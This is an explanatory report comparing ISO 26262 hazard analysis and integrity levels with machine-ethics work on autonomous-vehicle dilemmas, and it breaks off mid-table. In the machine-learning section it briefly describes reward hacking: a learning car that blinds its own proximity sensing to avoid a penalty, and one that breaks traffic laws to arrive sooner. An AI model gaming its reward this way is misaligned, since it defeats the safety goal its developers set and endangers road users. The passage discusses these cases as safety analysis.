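# Why functional safety engineering and machine ethics developed separately: autonomous vehicles, 2010 to 2020

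## Background: functional safety, machine ethics and autonomous vehicles

An autonomous vehicle, also called a self-driving or driverless car, is a road vehicle whose computer does the driving, whether or not a human has to be ready to take over. Between 2010 and 2020, autonomous vehicles went from a handful of research prototypes to a small commercial taxi service, and two groups of specialists studied the harm they might do. Functional safety engineers asked which parts could malfunction and how rigorously a manufacturer had to build each one. Machine ethicists asked what a car should do when every option would hurt somebody. The two groups mostly worked separately. The engineers came from work on chemical plants and aircraft, while the ethicists came from moral philosophy and artificial intelligence.

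### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its electronics either working correctly or failing in a predictable and safe way. In a chemical reactor with a pressure sensor, a controller and a relief valve, for example, functional safety includes whether the controller opens the valve when the pressure climbs. It does not include the thickness of the steel, although that also affects the reactor's safety.

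A Gresham College lecture traces many functional safety techniques to chemical plants and oil refineries that people ran by hand with valves and switches. Other histories place the field's origins in the military, nuclear and aerospace industries, followed by rail and process control. The chemical industry was less regulated than nuclear power or aviation and adopted safety engineering largely through its insurers, so its engineers called it "loss prevention".

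By the late 1980s, electronics and software were playing a growing part in systems that had run on relays and human controllers (EEJournal, 2017). This changed the safety problem, because relays wear out or stick in a few well-known ways, while software does not wear out but can contain errors from the day it ships, in every copy. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987. Feedback on those guidelines revealed demand for a single generic standard, and Brazendale (1995) described the draft that followed. The problems behind this work were often mundane. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) lists poor workmanship, documents that did not match the installed equipment, weak maintenance procedures and doubts about staff competence.

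The result was IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in parts from 1998 and revised in 2010. The standard aims to reduce risk to a tolerable level, not to zero. It has two basic ideas. The first is a safety lifecycle of sixteen phases, running from the initial concept through hazard analysis, design and operation to decommissioning, because a mistake at any stage can undo good work at the others. The second is a probabilistic treatment of device failure. Engineers can estimate how often a component will fail at random, and add redundancy until the probability of failure is low enough. They cannot estimate the rate of design errors in the same way, so they rely on reviews, tests, traceable requirements and competent people to control them.

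Fowler (2022) points out in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* that although the standard has its roots in the process industries, its sponsors always meant other sectors to adapt it. Railways adapted it for their signalling and control software. Aviation kept its own standards. The best known is DO-178, for airborne software, whose revision B appeared in 1992.

Carmakers were late to adopt a common standard for electronic safety. When anti-lock brakes and airbag controllers spread in the 1980s and 1990s, the industry had no such standard and each company relied on its own internal methods, according to RoboticLab's *Governance and Safety*. MISRA, a British industry consortium, published guidelines for vehicle software in 1994, but ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508, did not come out until November 2011. The first edition covered passenger cars up to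 3,500 kilograms, and the second, published in December 2018, covered all road vehicles except mopeds. Engineers who follow the standard rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, and the rating determines how rigorously they must build the function concerned.

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of injury caused by *malfunctioning behaviour* of the vehicle's electronics, meaning a failure or a departure from what the designers intended. If a car does exactly what its designers intended and somebody dies, there is no hazard under this definition. This was a sensible boundary for cars with drivers, because the driver was responsible for the driving.

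### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is research on how to make machines choose in morally acceptable ways. A common starting point is the 2000 paper *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. Allen (2010) recalls in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that the work began with a prominent AI researcher's list of topics on which philosophers could help, which included making a machine behave ethically. Allen, a philosopher of science and mind who had taken graduate courses in computing, recruited Varner, an ethicist, and asked whether a computer could compute what Kant's or Bentham's moral theory requires. The paper also proposed a "moral Turing test", which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers about morality from a person's.

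Early work in machine ethics distinguished the field from product safety. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) agreed that a robot that short-circuits and starts a fire is no more tolerable than a toaster that does the same. But they argued that a complex autonomous machine must also be able to recognise harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly, because hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute to it and no single person can foresee how it will respond to a new situation. Much the same worry had led functional safety engineers to standardise the development process. They tightened control over the people who build the machine, whereas Allen and colleagues wanted to put "ethical subroutines" into the machine itself.

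James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, supplied the vocabulary in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), which sorts machines by how much ethics they contain. "Ethical impact agents" merely do good or harm, as a watch does when it gets its owner to appointments on time. "Implicit ethical agents" have ethical considerations built into their design, typically safety or security, as in a cockpit alarm that warns of approaching ground or a cash machine that pays out the right amount. "Explicit ethical agents" would apply principles to a situation to decide for themselves what to do. "Full ethical agents", such as adult humans, also have consciousness, intentions and free will. Moor approved of implicit agents but thought explicit ones were the proper target, and that stopping short of them was "to be content with too little". By this scheme, an airbag controller that conforms to ISO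 26262 is an implicit agent, and so is nearly everything else that functional safety engineers produce.

Machine ethics quickly acquired its own symposium and books. The contents list for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005) has nineteen papers, on subjects such as Asimov's laws of robotics, utilitarian robots and the logic of obligation. None has hazard analysis or a safety standard in its title. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) contrasts top-down methods, which give a machine explicit moral rules, with bottom-up methods, in which it learns from examples. It also separates "operational morality", where designers foresee the situations and fix the right response in advance, from "functional morality", where the machine has some capacity to detect and weigh moral considerations. (The second term is unrelated to functional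 safety.) In the introduction to the 2011 essay collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson define the subject as ethics for machines, in contrast to ethics for the people who use them.

Some researchers wrote working programs. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) describes one of the first, a utilitarian adviser named Jeremy, after Bentham. For each person an action would affect, the user entered the intensity, duration and probability of the pleasure or displeasure. Jeremy multiplied the three numbers, added up the products for each action and recommended the action with the highest total. On its intensity scale from 2 to −2, a harm of −2 that lasts ten days and has a 50% chance of happening counts as −10. Engineers do a somewhat similar assessment under ISO 26262, which also weighs the severity of a harm and its likelihood, but they do it before the car exists,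 to decide how carefully to build a part, whereas Jeremy did it to choose an action.

### The trolley problem

When machine ethicists turned to transport, they already had an example from a 1967 essay on abortion by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto another where there is one. Most people think the driver should steer onto the second track. She compared this case with that of a judge who can stop a deadly riot only by having an innocent man executed. In both cases one person dies and several live, yet hardly anyone thinks the judge may have the man executed. Foot suggested that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will harm someone either way, so he should harm fewer people, whereas the judge would be harming one person in order to help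 others.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the puzzle the trolley problem in 1976 and added variants. In one, a bystander, not the driver, stands at the switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone, yet most people still think he may turn the trolley. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people object. Foot and Thomson were testing moral principles, not advising on how to run trams, so they made the outcomes certain and the options few. Only the moral difference between the cases could then explain a reader's verdict.

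Allen and colleagues applied the trolley case to real machines in 2006. They argued that dilemmas "not unlike the basic trolley case" would become more likely as rail networks grew more complex, but cited no accident in support. Driverless trains already ran at airports and on metro lines in Paris and Copenhagen. Within a few years, other writers had applied the example to road vehicles.

### Autonomous vehicles from 2010 to 2020

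Two German vehicles drove themselves on public roads in 1994, and in 2007 several teams completed a race that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in a mock city. In October 2010 Google announced a larger project, a fleet of seven cars that had covered more than 140,000 miles with occasional human intervention. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) reports that Audi, BMW, Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Toyota all announced their own research efforts over the next three years.

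| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | Google announces its test fleet |
| 2011–2012 | Nevada, Florida and California pass laws on autonomous vehicles |
| November 2011 | First edition of ISO 26262 |
| May 2013 | The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, defines levels of automation |
| October 2015 | Tesla releases its Autopilot driver-assistance system to owners |
| May 2016 | A Tesla driver using Autopilot dies in a collision with a lorry in Florida |
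| December 2016 | Google's project becomes a separate company, Waymo |
| March 2018 | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona |
| December 2018 | Second edition of ISO 26262; Waymo starts a paid taxi service near Phoenix |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix |

Writers in both fields constantly refer to "levels" of automation, which this report distinguishes by who has to watch the road. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human must supervise and may have to take over without notice. Autopilot was a Level 2 system. At Level 3 the human may look away but must take over after a reasonable warning. Above Level 3, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. NHTSA's 2013 scale stopped at Level 4, a car that can make an entire trip unaided. The engineering society SAE published a rival scale in 2014, which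 NHTSA adopted in 2016. SAE's Level 4 covers cars that need no human under limited conditions, such as in a mapped district or in good weather, and its Level 5 covers cars that need none anywhere. "Level 4" therefore means a more capable car in a text from 2013 than in one from 2018.

### The bus on the bridge

In November 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus published a short essay on the *New Yorker*'s website, also under the title "Moral Machines", about a car on a bridge and an errant school bus. Goodall, a research scientist at a transport research centre in Virginia, adapted the example. An autonomous vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus coming the other way suddenly veers into its lane. The car has three options:

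- It can swerve left and off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself.
- It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash involving both vehicles.
- It can try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, nobody crashes, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely. If it does not swing back, the two collide at their front corners, which is more dangerous for the people inside than a full frontal impact.

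Goodall stresses that the car can only predict these outcomes, with a confidence that depends on its sensors, and that a programmer will have decided the logic of the choice months or years earlier. Both points make the case more complicated than Foot's tram. Nothing in the car has malfunctioned, so the event falls outside the ISO 26262 definition of a hazard.

That same November, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and the psychologist Azim Shariff first met in person, in a driverless car in Abu Dhabi, according to Lester's *A study on driverless-car ethics offers a troubling look into our values*. They later ran the largest survey of whom such cars should save.

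### Neighbouring fields

Machine ethics is the part of AI ethics that concerns the machine's own choices, though the two are easily confused. AI ethics is the wider study of how AI affects people and societies, including fairness, accountability and privacy. Most of it concerns the conduct of the people and companies that build and use the systems.

AI alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Its early authors, who around 2012 often called their goal "friendly AI" (FAI), were thinking of machines far more capable than a car. Marcus's essay linked to a paper from one of their organisations, the Singularity Institute. A member of the forum LessWrong reported this in a post, *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, but noted that the discussion was mainly about self-driving cars and robot soldiers "rather than FAI".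 Machine ethicists also distanced themselves from this work. Allen wanted to avoid science fiction and focus on the coming decade, and was more pessimistic than those who predicted a rapid take-off in machine intelligence within 25 to 30 years.

### Four possible explanations

Why did the engineers and the ethicists work apart? There are four candidate explanations, and more than one of them may be true.

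1. They were asking different questions. Malfunction is one problem and choosing between harms is another, so the separation may have been a reasonable division of labour. In that case little of importance should have fallen between the two.
2. They had different training, venues and standards bodies. Engineers settle matters in companies and committees, philosophers in journals and seminars, and Allen was already remarking in 2010 on how hard it was to bring "the two cultures together".
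3. Liability and commercial incentives kept manufacturers away from ethics. A company that writes down whom its car will hit may be writing evidence for a future plaintiff, while conformity with a recognised standard helps its defence.
4. Media and funding attention favoured the dilemmas. A car that must choose whom to kill makes a better headline, and perhaps a better grant application, than a faulty brake controller, and that may have drawn ethicists towards rare cases in which engineers saw little use.

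## Safety standards: hazard analysis and integrity levels

Safety standards show how engineers framed risk, because engineers from rival companies and different countries had to agree on the definitions and tables in them. A draft becomes an ISO standard only if at least 75% of the voting national bodies approve it. Most of the framing in ISO 26262 is in Part 3, which covers the concept phase, when engineers work out what could go wrong with a vehicle function before they design it in detail. They do this through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), the first edition of Part 3, a HARA is meant to identify and categorise the hazards that malfunctions can trigger and to set safety goals that avoid "unreasonable risk".

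### The steps of a hazard analysis

Carmakers rarely publish their hazard analyses, but a research centre of the US Department of Transportation has published one in full. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) analyses a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane.

Becker and colleagues began by defining the *item*, ISO's term for the system under analysis. An item definition covers what the system does, the conditions in which it works, the laws that apply to it and what it needs from other systems. They listed 24 functions, such as detecting the left lane marking and calculating the steering force needed to bring the car back to its path.

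Becker and colleagues next looked for malfunctions using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. The analyst applies a fixed list of guidewords to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked. For the steering calculation, "incorrect direction" means that the controller turns the wheel clockwise instead of anticlockwise. They found 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could endanger somebody. They combined these with the results of a second method, STPA, to identify five hazards for the whole vehicle, including excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane and an unexpected loss of the system.

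A hazard's danger depends on where the car is, so the team also wrote 48 driving situations. They built these from four variables: the car's speed, the type of road, whether the car was manoeuvring and whether pedestrians were present. A hazard in a particular situation is a *hazardous event*. Engineers rate each event on three scales:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
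|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

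Exposure measures how often the car is in the driving situation, not how often the fault occurs. The analyst assumes the fault will happen at some point and estimates how likely the car is to be in a dangerous situation when it does. Driving fast on a divided highway is rated E4 because it takes up more than 10% of a typical car's operating time. The German carmakers' association publishes standard exposure values for many situations.

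Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes the benchmark as an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. The people involved can also include passengers and people near the car.

The engineer then looks up the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) in this table:

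| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM, or "quality management", means that ordinary engineering practice is enough. Schildbach's shortcut for the whole table is to add the three class numbers. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Any lower total is QM, as is any event with a zero on one of the scales. Half of the 36 combinations are QM and only one is D.

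The last step is to write a safety goal for each hazard. Each goal takes the highest ASIL its hazard received in any situation. One goal for lane centring, rated ASIL D, was to prevent excessive steering that makes the car leave its lane or the road.

These tables come from the 2011 edition. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), was still in force in December 2026. Its list of main changes includes motorcycles, semiconductors and cyber-security but not the rating table. For the third edition, DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body, lists a working draft of Part 3 with a new title, "Product development at the item level". UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gives 2027 as the earliest publication date. The ratings are still in use. According to iTeh's *May 2026* (2026), a new standard for steering systems without a mechanical link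 to the wheels has five safety goals, each rated ASIL D or B.

### What an integrity level demands

An ASIL sets how rigorously engineers must build and check whatever fulfils the safety goal. Every requirement derived from the goal inherits its ASIL, and so does any hardware or software that implements the requirement. If a component serves several goals, the highest level applies. Engineers can lower the level by splitting a requirement between redundant parts, if the parts are sufficiently independent. For example, two headlights built to ASIL A can together satisfy an ASIL B requirement.

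For software, the demands take the form of recommended techniques. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 of them in the part of the standard on software, and reproduced this table of ways to handle errors:

| Technique | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation (keeping reduced service after a fault) | + | + | ++ | ++ |
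| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Error-correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended" and "o" means that ISO makes no recommendation. A company may use a different technique if it can justify the substitution. Checks also become stricter as the ASIL rises. At ASIL A, colleagues can review a design in an informal walkthrough, but higher levels call for formal inspections. At C and D, engineers must also validate the design by running it as a simulation or a prototype.

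Hardware has numerical targets as well. Engineers measure the rate of random failures in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Schildbach gives the limit as 10 FIT for a safety goal at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL B or C. In a fleet of a million cars that each run for 400 hours a year, 10 FIT comes to about four failures a year.

### Fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis

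To check whether a design meets such targets, engineers mostly rely on two older techniques. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the individual parts and lists the ways each can fail, the possible causes and the effects on the vehicle. Becker and colleagues found 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults in and around the lane-centring system. One failure mode was a wrong steering calculation, which could result from a short circuit, a broken connection, corrupted software or a flaw in the algorithm. Raytheon, the American defence contractor, carried out an FMEA of automated vehicles and concluded that reliability requirements rise considerably with each step in automation, and that the redundancy needed to meet them makes the vehicle highly complex.

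A fault tree works down from an accident or dangerous failure to its causes. Suppose a car loses its brakes if its main and backup controllers both fail, or if their shared power supply fails. The analyst joins the two controllers with an AND gate and joins that pair to the power supply with an OR gate. If each controller has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. If the power supply has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, it contributes ten times as much risk as the pair of controllers, so improving it would reduce the risk most.

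The calculation does not hold if both controllers run the same faulty program, because then they fail together. Having two teams write separate programs does not reliably prevent this. Schildbach notes that experiments have found that independent teams tend to make the same mistakes.

Neither technique helps to choose between two harms. An analyst could include an oncoming bus in a fault tree as an external event and calculate how often it would lead to a crash, but this would not help to decide which way the car should steer.

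### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

The parent standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each corresponds to a range of target failure rates. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, sets out both scales, one for functions that act only occasionally and one for functions that run all the time or that the plant calls on often:

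| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

An engineer determines a SIL by comparing the risk without protection to the risk the owner or regulator will tolerate. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would reach a dangerous level once a year, and the tolerable rate of explosions is one in 5,000 years. The relief system can then fail on no more than one demand in 5,000, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which makes it SIL 3.

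This suits a plant with a separate protection system and a known rate of dangerous events. A car has neither, since its steering and brakes are both the source of the danger and the protection against it. The motor industry's 1994 MISRA guidelines for vehicle software, which Redmill also describes, therefore based the integrity level entirely on how well the people in the car could control it after a failure. The five categories ran from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable". MISRA expressed their failure rates in words, such as "extremely improbable", because nobody could measure such low rates in software with any confidence. ISO 26262 added severity and exposure to controllability.

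Engineers therefore use an ASIL to grade how dangerous a hazard is and decide how much effort to put into controlling it, while a SIL starts from the amount of risk to be removed. ISO also sets a numerical hardware limit for ASIL D of 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. ISO publishes no conversion between the scales, although engineers commonly treat ASIL D as similar to SIL 3. The difference matters here because somebody must state a tolerable rate of accidents to calculate a SIL, whereas a company can complete an ASIL rating without anyone writing down how many deaths would be acceptable.

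### Rating a brake failure

For example, the computer in a driverless taxi might lose the ability to apply the brakes in city traffic. The taxi could kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. It spends most of its operating time on city streets, so the exposure is E4. Nobody on board can stop it, so the controllability is C3. The total is 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. The safety goal is to prevent the loss of braking, and engineers would probably meet it with a second, independent way to stop the car.

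The missing driver's effect on this rating depends on the fault. Loss of braking on all four wheels is a standard example of ASIL D even in an ordinary car, because a driver with no brakes can do very little. But if only the computer's brake command fails, and an attentive driver still has a working pedal, an analyst could justify a controllability class of C2 or even C1, which would lower the rating to ASIL C or B.

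Becker and colleagues likewise rated an unexpected loss of their lane-centring system at ASIL B if an attentive driver was supervising and at ASIL D if the driver was inattentive or the car was at Level 3 or above. They treated inattention as foreseeable misuse because they had found several reports of it. One study they cite found that a distracted driver starts steering about 0.7 seconds after a warning, while others suggest that the driver's attention takes around ten seconds to return to the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and nearly 280 metres in ten seconds.

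According to Becker and colleagues, ISO gives no clear guidance on controllability at Levels 4 and 5. They chose C3 throughout as the most cautious option. Schildbach also expected controllability to rise to C3 generally, because the person on board may be blind or have never learned to drive. With controllability fixed at C3, nine of the 12 combinations of severity and exposure receive an ASIL, compared with three at C1. Removing the driver therefore raises ratings and leaves engineers with only severity and exposure to separate serious hazards from less serious ones.

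The change of rating reflects only one of the driver's two roles. A human driver is a backup for failing machinery and also decides whether to brake, swerve or hit something. Under C3, engineers must make up for the loss of the backup by building the machinery more carefully. The table doesn't cover the transfer of the driver's decisions to the computer.

### Rating the bus on the bridge

In Goodall's example of the bus on the bridge, nothing in the car malfunctions, so an engineer who follows ISO 26262 would never reach the step of rating the event. The 48 driving situations that Becker and colleagues used would not describe it properly either, because they include evasive steering but pedestrians are the only other road users.

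Suppose the engineer rates the event anyway. It could kill people, so it is S3, and no driver can intervene, so it is C3. But a car will hardly ever meet a bus in its own lane on a bridge with no room to escape, so the exposure is E1. The total is 7, which gives ASIL A, the grade engineers typically give to a tail light. If the engineer considers the situation unlikely enough for E0, the event gets no ASIL.

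This result makes sense as a way to allocate effort to faults. An engineer with a limited budget should spend more of it on a brake fault in a city taxi, which is dangerous nearly all the time, than on a fault that can hurt someone only when the car is on a narrow bridge.

The same reasoning does not apply to the bus, because low exposure lowers the rated risk of a fault, and the bus is dangerous without any fault in the car. Suppose a typical car would meet such an event once in 10,000 years of driving. In the fleet of a million cars, that is 100 events a year, compared with four random brake failures if the hardware just meets the ASIL D limit. The 10,000 years is an invented figure, and real dilemmas may be much rarer. But the example shows that an event in a low exposure class can still be more common than the failures that receive an ASIL D.

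Assigning the hazardous event a higher ASIL would not settle the ethical question either. Engineers could build the emergency steering to ASIL D so that it reliably carried out the specified maneuver, but someone would still have to specify whether the car should swerve off the bridge or into the bus.

### Value judgements in the tables

ISO 26262 contains moral judgements. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", but its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) has no step for finding out what those concepts are. In practice, as Becker and colleagues explain, engineers deal with unreasonable risk by following the standard's recommendations, and the industry treats the remaining risk as acceptable. In effect, the committee that wrote the standard has already decided which risks are morally acceptable for everyone who uses its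 tables.

Some of the standard's choices are easy to defend. It defines harm as injury to people, which excludes damage to property and the death of an animal. The severity scale applies equally to passengers, pedestrians and drivers of other cars, whether old or young. The rule that a hazard takes its worst rating is also cautious.

Other choices, such as those in ISO's severity scale, are more open to dispute. The scale stops at S3, so a fault that could kill one person gets the same rating as one that could kill a busload of people. Philippa Foot's tram case depends on the difference between one death and five, which the scale cannot express. Under the method ISO offers for assigning severity, a fault is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury in the top two grades of a six-grade medical scale, so a fault with an 8% chance can end up in S2.

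Adding up the classes also fixes a trade-off between death and frequency. An uncontrollable event that could kill, in a situation of medium probability (S3, E3, C3), is rated ASIL C. So is an uncontrollable event that the victim would probably survive, in a situation of high probability (S2, E4, C3). This trade-off may be reasonable, but it is a moral one, and an engineer who reads the result from a table makes it without having to think about it.

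The table also has no column for whether the person in danger chose to ride in the car, profits from it or was just walking past. Exposure describes how a typical vehicle spends its time. A car may seldom share the road with a wheelchair user, so an analyst could rate that situation E1 or E2, even though the wheelchair user shares the road with cars on every trip. Controllability has a similar bias, because a hazard gets a lower rating if people can escape it by reacting quickly, which some people cannot do.

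The classes also leave room for discretion, because "low" and "medium" probability are loose terms and two manufacturers can rate the same hazard differently. SAE issued separate guidance, J2980, to make the ratings more consistent. The rating can also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the item. Becker and colleagues give the example of a car that veers unintentionally. This hazard may receive a lower ASIL in an analysis of the brakes than in an analysis of the steering, because only in the first can the analyst assume that the driver still has working steering.

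This is evidence that the engineers and the ethicists had some questions in common. The engineers had to decide how to weigh deaths against injuries and whose reactions to rely on, which moral philosophers also study. They decided in committee, for cases where a system had a fault, and in a form that made the answers look technical.

### Criticism within the safety profession

Safety engineers have criticised safety integrity levels (SILs) for decades, mostly on the grounds that a level does not measure safety. A company can measure how often a relay fails, but it cannot test software for long enough to demonstrate a rate of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years. Instead, it follows the development process for the level it needs. Redmill quotes two other engineers who warn against the false argument that a system has a certain SIL because that SIL was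 required and the process for it was followed. In the lecture notes *Safety Integrity Levels*, Johnson calls this argument circular and asks whether anyone can measure the success of the process. *Software SILs*, in the newsletter of the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, says there is "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the target failure rates.

Redmill listed a dozen problems. Suppliers had begun to advertise a "SIL 3 pump", although safety depends on where the buyer installs the pump and what it has to do there. Someone had told him that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", a rule that a British defence standard allowed under strict conditions and IEC 61508 did not. He also noted that a safety system can create dangers. For example, a fire-suppression system can release its gas into a room full of people when there is no fire, and an analyst who considers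 only its failure to act will miss this danger.

In *Issues in Safety Assurance*, a 2003 conference talk, the British software engineer Martyn Thomas asked his audience to agree that integrity levels "are harmful to safety and should be abandoned", and called for a new basis for certifying software.

Redmill himself did not go that far. He regarded the SIL as a convenient but not indispensable tool, since engineers could use the target failure rate directly to choose a development process. By 2000 the standards already promoted SILs and companies used them, so he thought it more useful to teach people to use them properly. iESM's *Application Note 9*, part of a handbook on engineering safety management, takes the same position and offers guidance on avoiding misuse. *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements* (Abrahamsen and Røed, 2010) would keep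 the levels but change how engineers verify them, because a single probability can hide how little anyone knows about the system.

Schildbach offers a more positive defence in his account of ISO 26262. Since nobody can test software exhaustively, most specialists agree that its quality depends most on the development process, which integrity levels control. He also argues that the failure rates in the standard are development targets, and that finished systems fail far less often than these targets allow. This is a fair reason to keep the process, but it does not answer the charge of circularity. Answering that would require showing that systems built to a higher level fail less often, and by how much.

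The critics mostly argued about whether a system reaches its target, but Redmill also questioned how people set the target. British law requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle known as ALARP. What is practicable depends on the available designs and their costs, which engineers learn only once they start designing, and it can change later as technology gets cheaper. But a SIL comes from an opinion about tolerable risk at the start of a project. Redmill called tolerability "a touchy matter to decide on", and worried that choosing a SIL settled it before anyone knew how much safer the system could be.

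## Engineering studies of where the standards fell short

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can write down what software should do and then check that it does it. By the mid-2010s, they could no longer do this for much of the software in an autonomous vehicle. Developers trained neural networks on labelled images to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and road signs, and nobody wrote the rules that the networks followed. Several groups of safety engineers reviewed their methods to see which still worked, and some designed new ones.

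### Machine learning and ISO 26262

Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo reviewed all ten parts of the first edition. They found five areas where a trained component needs different treatment from a programmed one: the definition of a hazard, fault analysis, the use of training data, the share of the system that uses machine learning, and the list of required software techniques.

Training data causes the most trouble. Under ISO 26262, engineers refine a safety goal into requirements, then a design, then code, and they check each step against the one before. An assessor can then trace the code back to the hazard it helps to prevent. A training set breaks this chain because it consists of examples. These cannot cover every input, and they may include few dangerous cases because such cases are rare, so a network that handles every example correctly can still be wrong about a new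 input.

Some tasks may have no complete specification. Salay and colleagues considered how to specify pedestrian recognition, a question Spanfelner and colleagues had raised at a Munich conference in 2012. Rules capture only part of what makes something a pedestrian. A developer can require a pedestrian to be less than nine feet tall, which filters out some false detections, but a statue can also pass that test. People learn such categories partly from examples, so machine learning may be the only practical way to build the function. Salay and colleagues therefore wanted ISO to relax its demand for a complete specification in these cases and ask for other protection, such as running two pedestrian recognisers trained on different data and treating any disagreement between them as a warning.

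The engineers discussed this as a problem of coverage, but it also affects who gets protection. If wheelchair users seldom appear in the training images, the network will probably miss them more often, so whoever decides what the images must include also decides how to distribute that risk.

The definition of a hazard was also too narrow. It did not cover the danger that a driver would come to rely on automated steering and gradually lose the skill to intervene, so Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition that covers the interaction between people and the car.

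Salay and colleagues argued that some new kinds of hazard still fit ISO 26262, including one they drew from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. It arises in systems that learn by trial and error from a reward, a score that the developers define. If the developers deduct points whenever a car drives too close to another vehicle, the car may learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is, and so avoid the penalty without keeping its distance. Salay and colleagues argued that this failure fits the standard because engineers can trace it to a fault in the reward. This is reasonable for the sensor example. But they also gave the example of a car that breaks traffic laws to arrive sooner, and an engineer can call that car's reward faulty only after deciding how much a quick journey is worth compared with obeying the law.

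Fault analysis needed the least change. Machine learning introduces new faults, such as a badly chosen network structure or a flawed training set, but they all lead to a wrong output for some input, a kind of failure engineers already analyse in ordinary software.

Salay and colleagues advised against "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. ISO 26262 relies on dividing software into small parts that people can inspect separately. An end-to-end network has no stable parts of that kind, because retraining it on slightly different data can completely rearrange its internal structure. Tesla and the British company Wayve nevertheless built later systems around end-to-end learning.

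The last area was the list of 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual units of software. Salay and colleagues checked each of the 34 against machine learning and found that about 40% did not apply at all. One of these forbids programmers to use a variable name for two purposes, which means nothing in a neural network. Other techniques carried over. For example, an engineer can inject faults into a network by cutting connections or changing weights at random, much as one would corrupt a value in a program. They assumed that people still program the overall architecture, so the share that does not apply would probably be higher for an end-to-end system.

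A missing technique matters more if it is one that finds errors. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, calculated how much of ISO's verification and testing survives, giving more weight to the techniques that ISO recommends most strongly:

| Situation | Verification still applicable | Testing still applicable |
|---|---|---|
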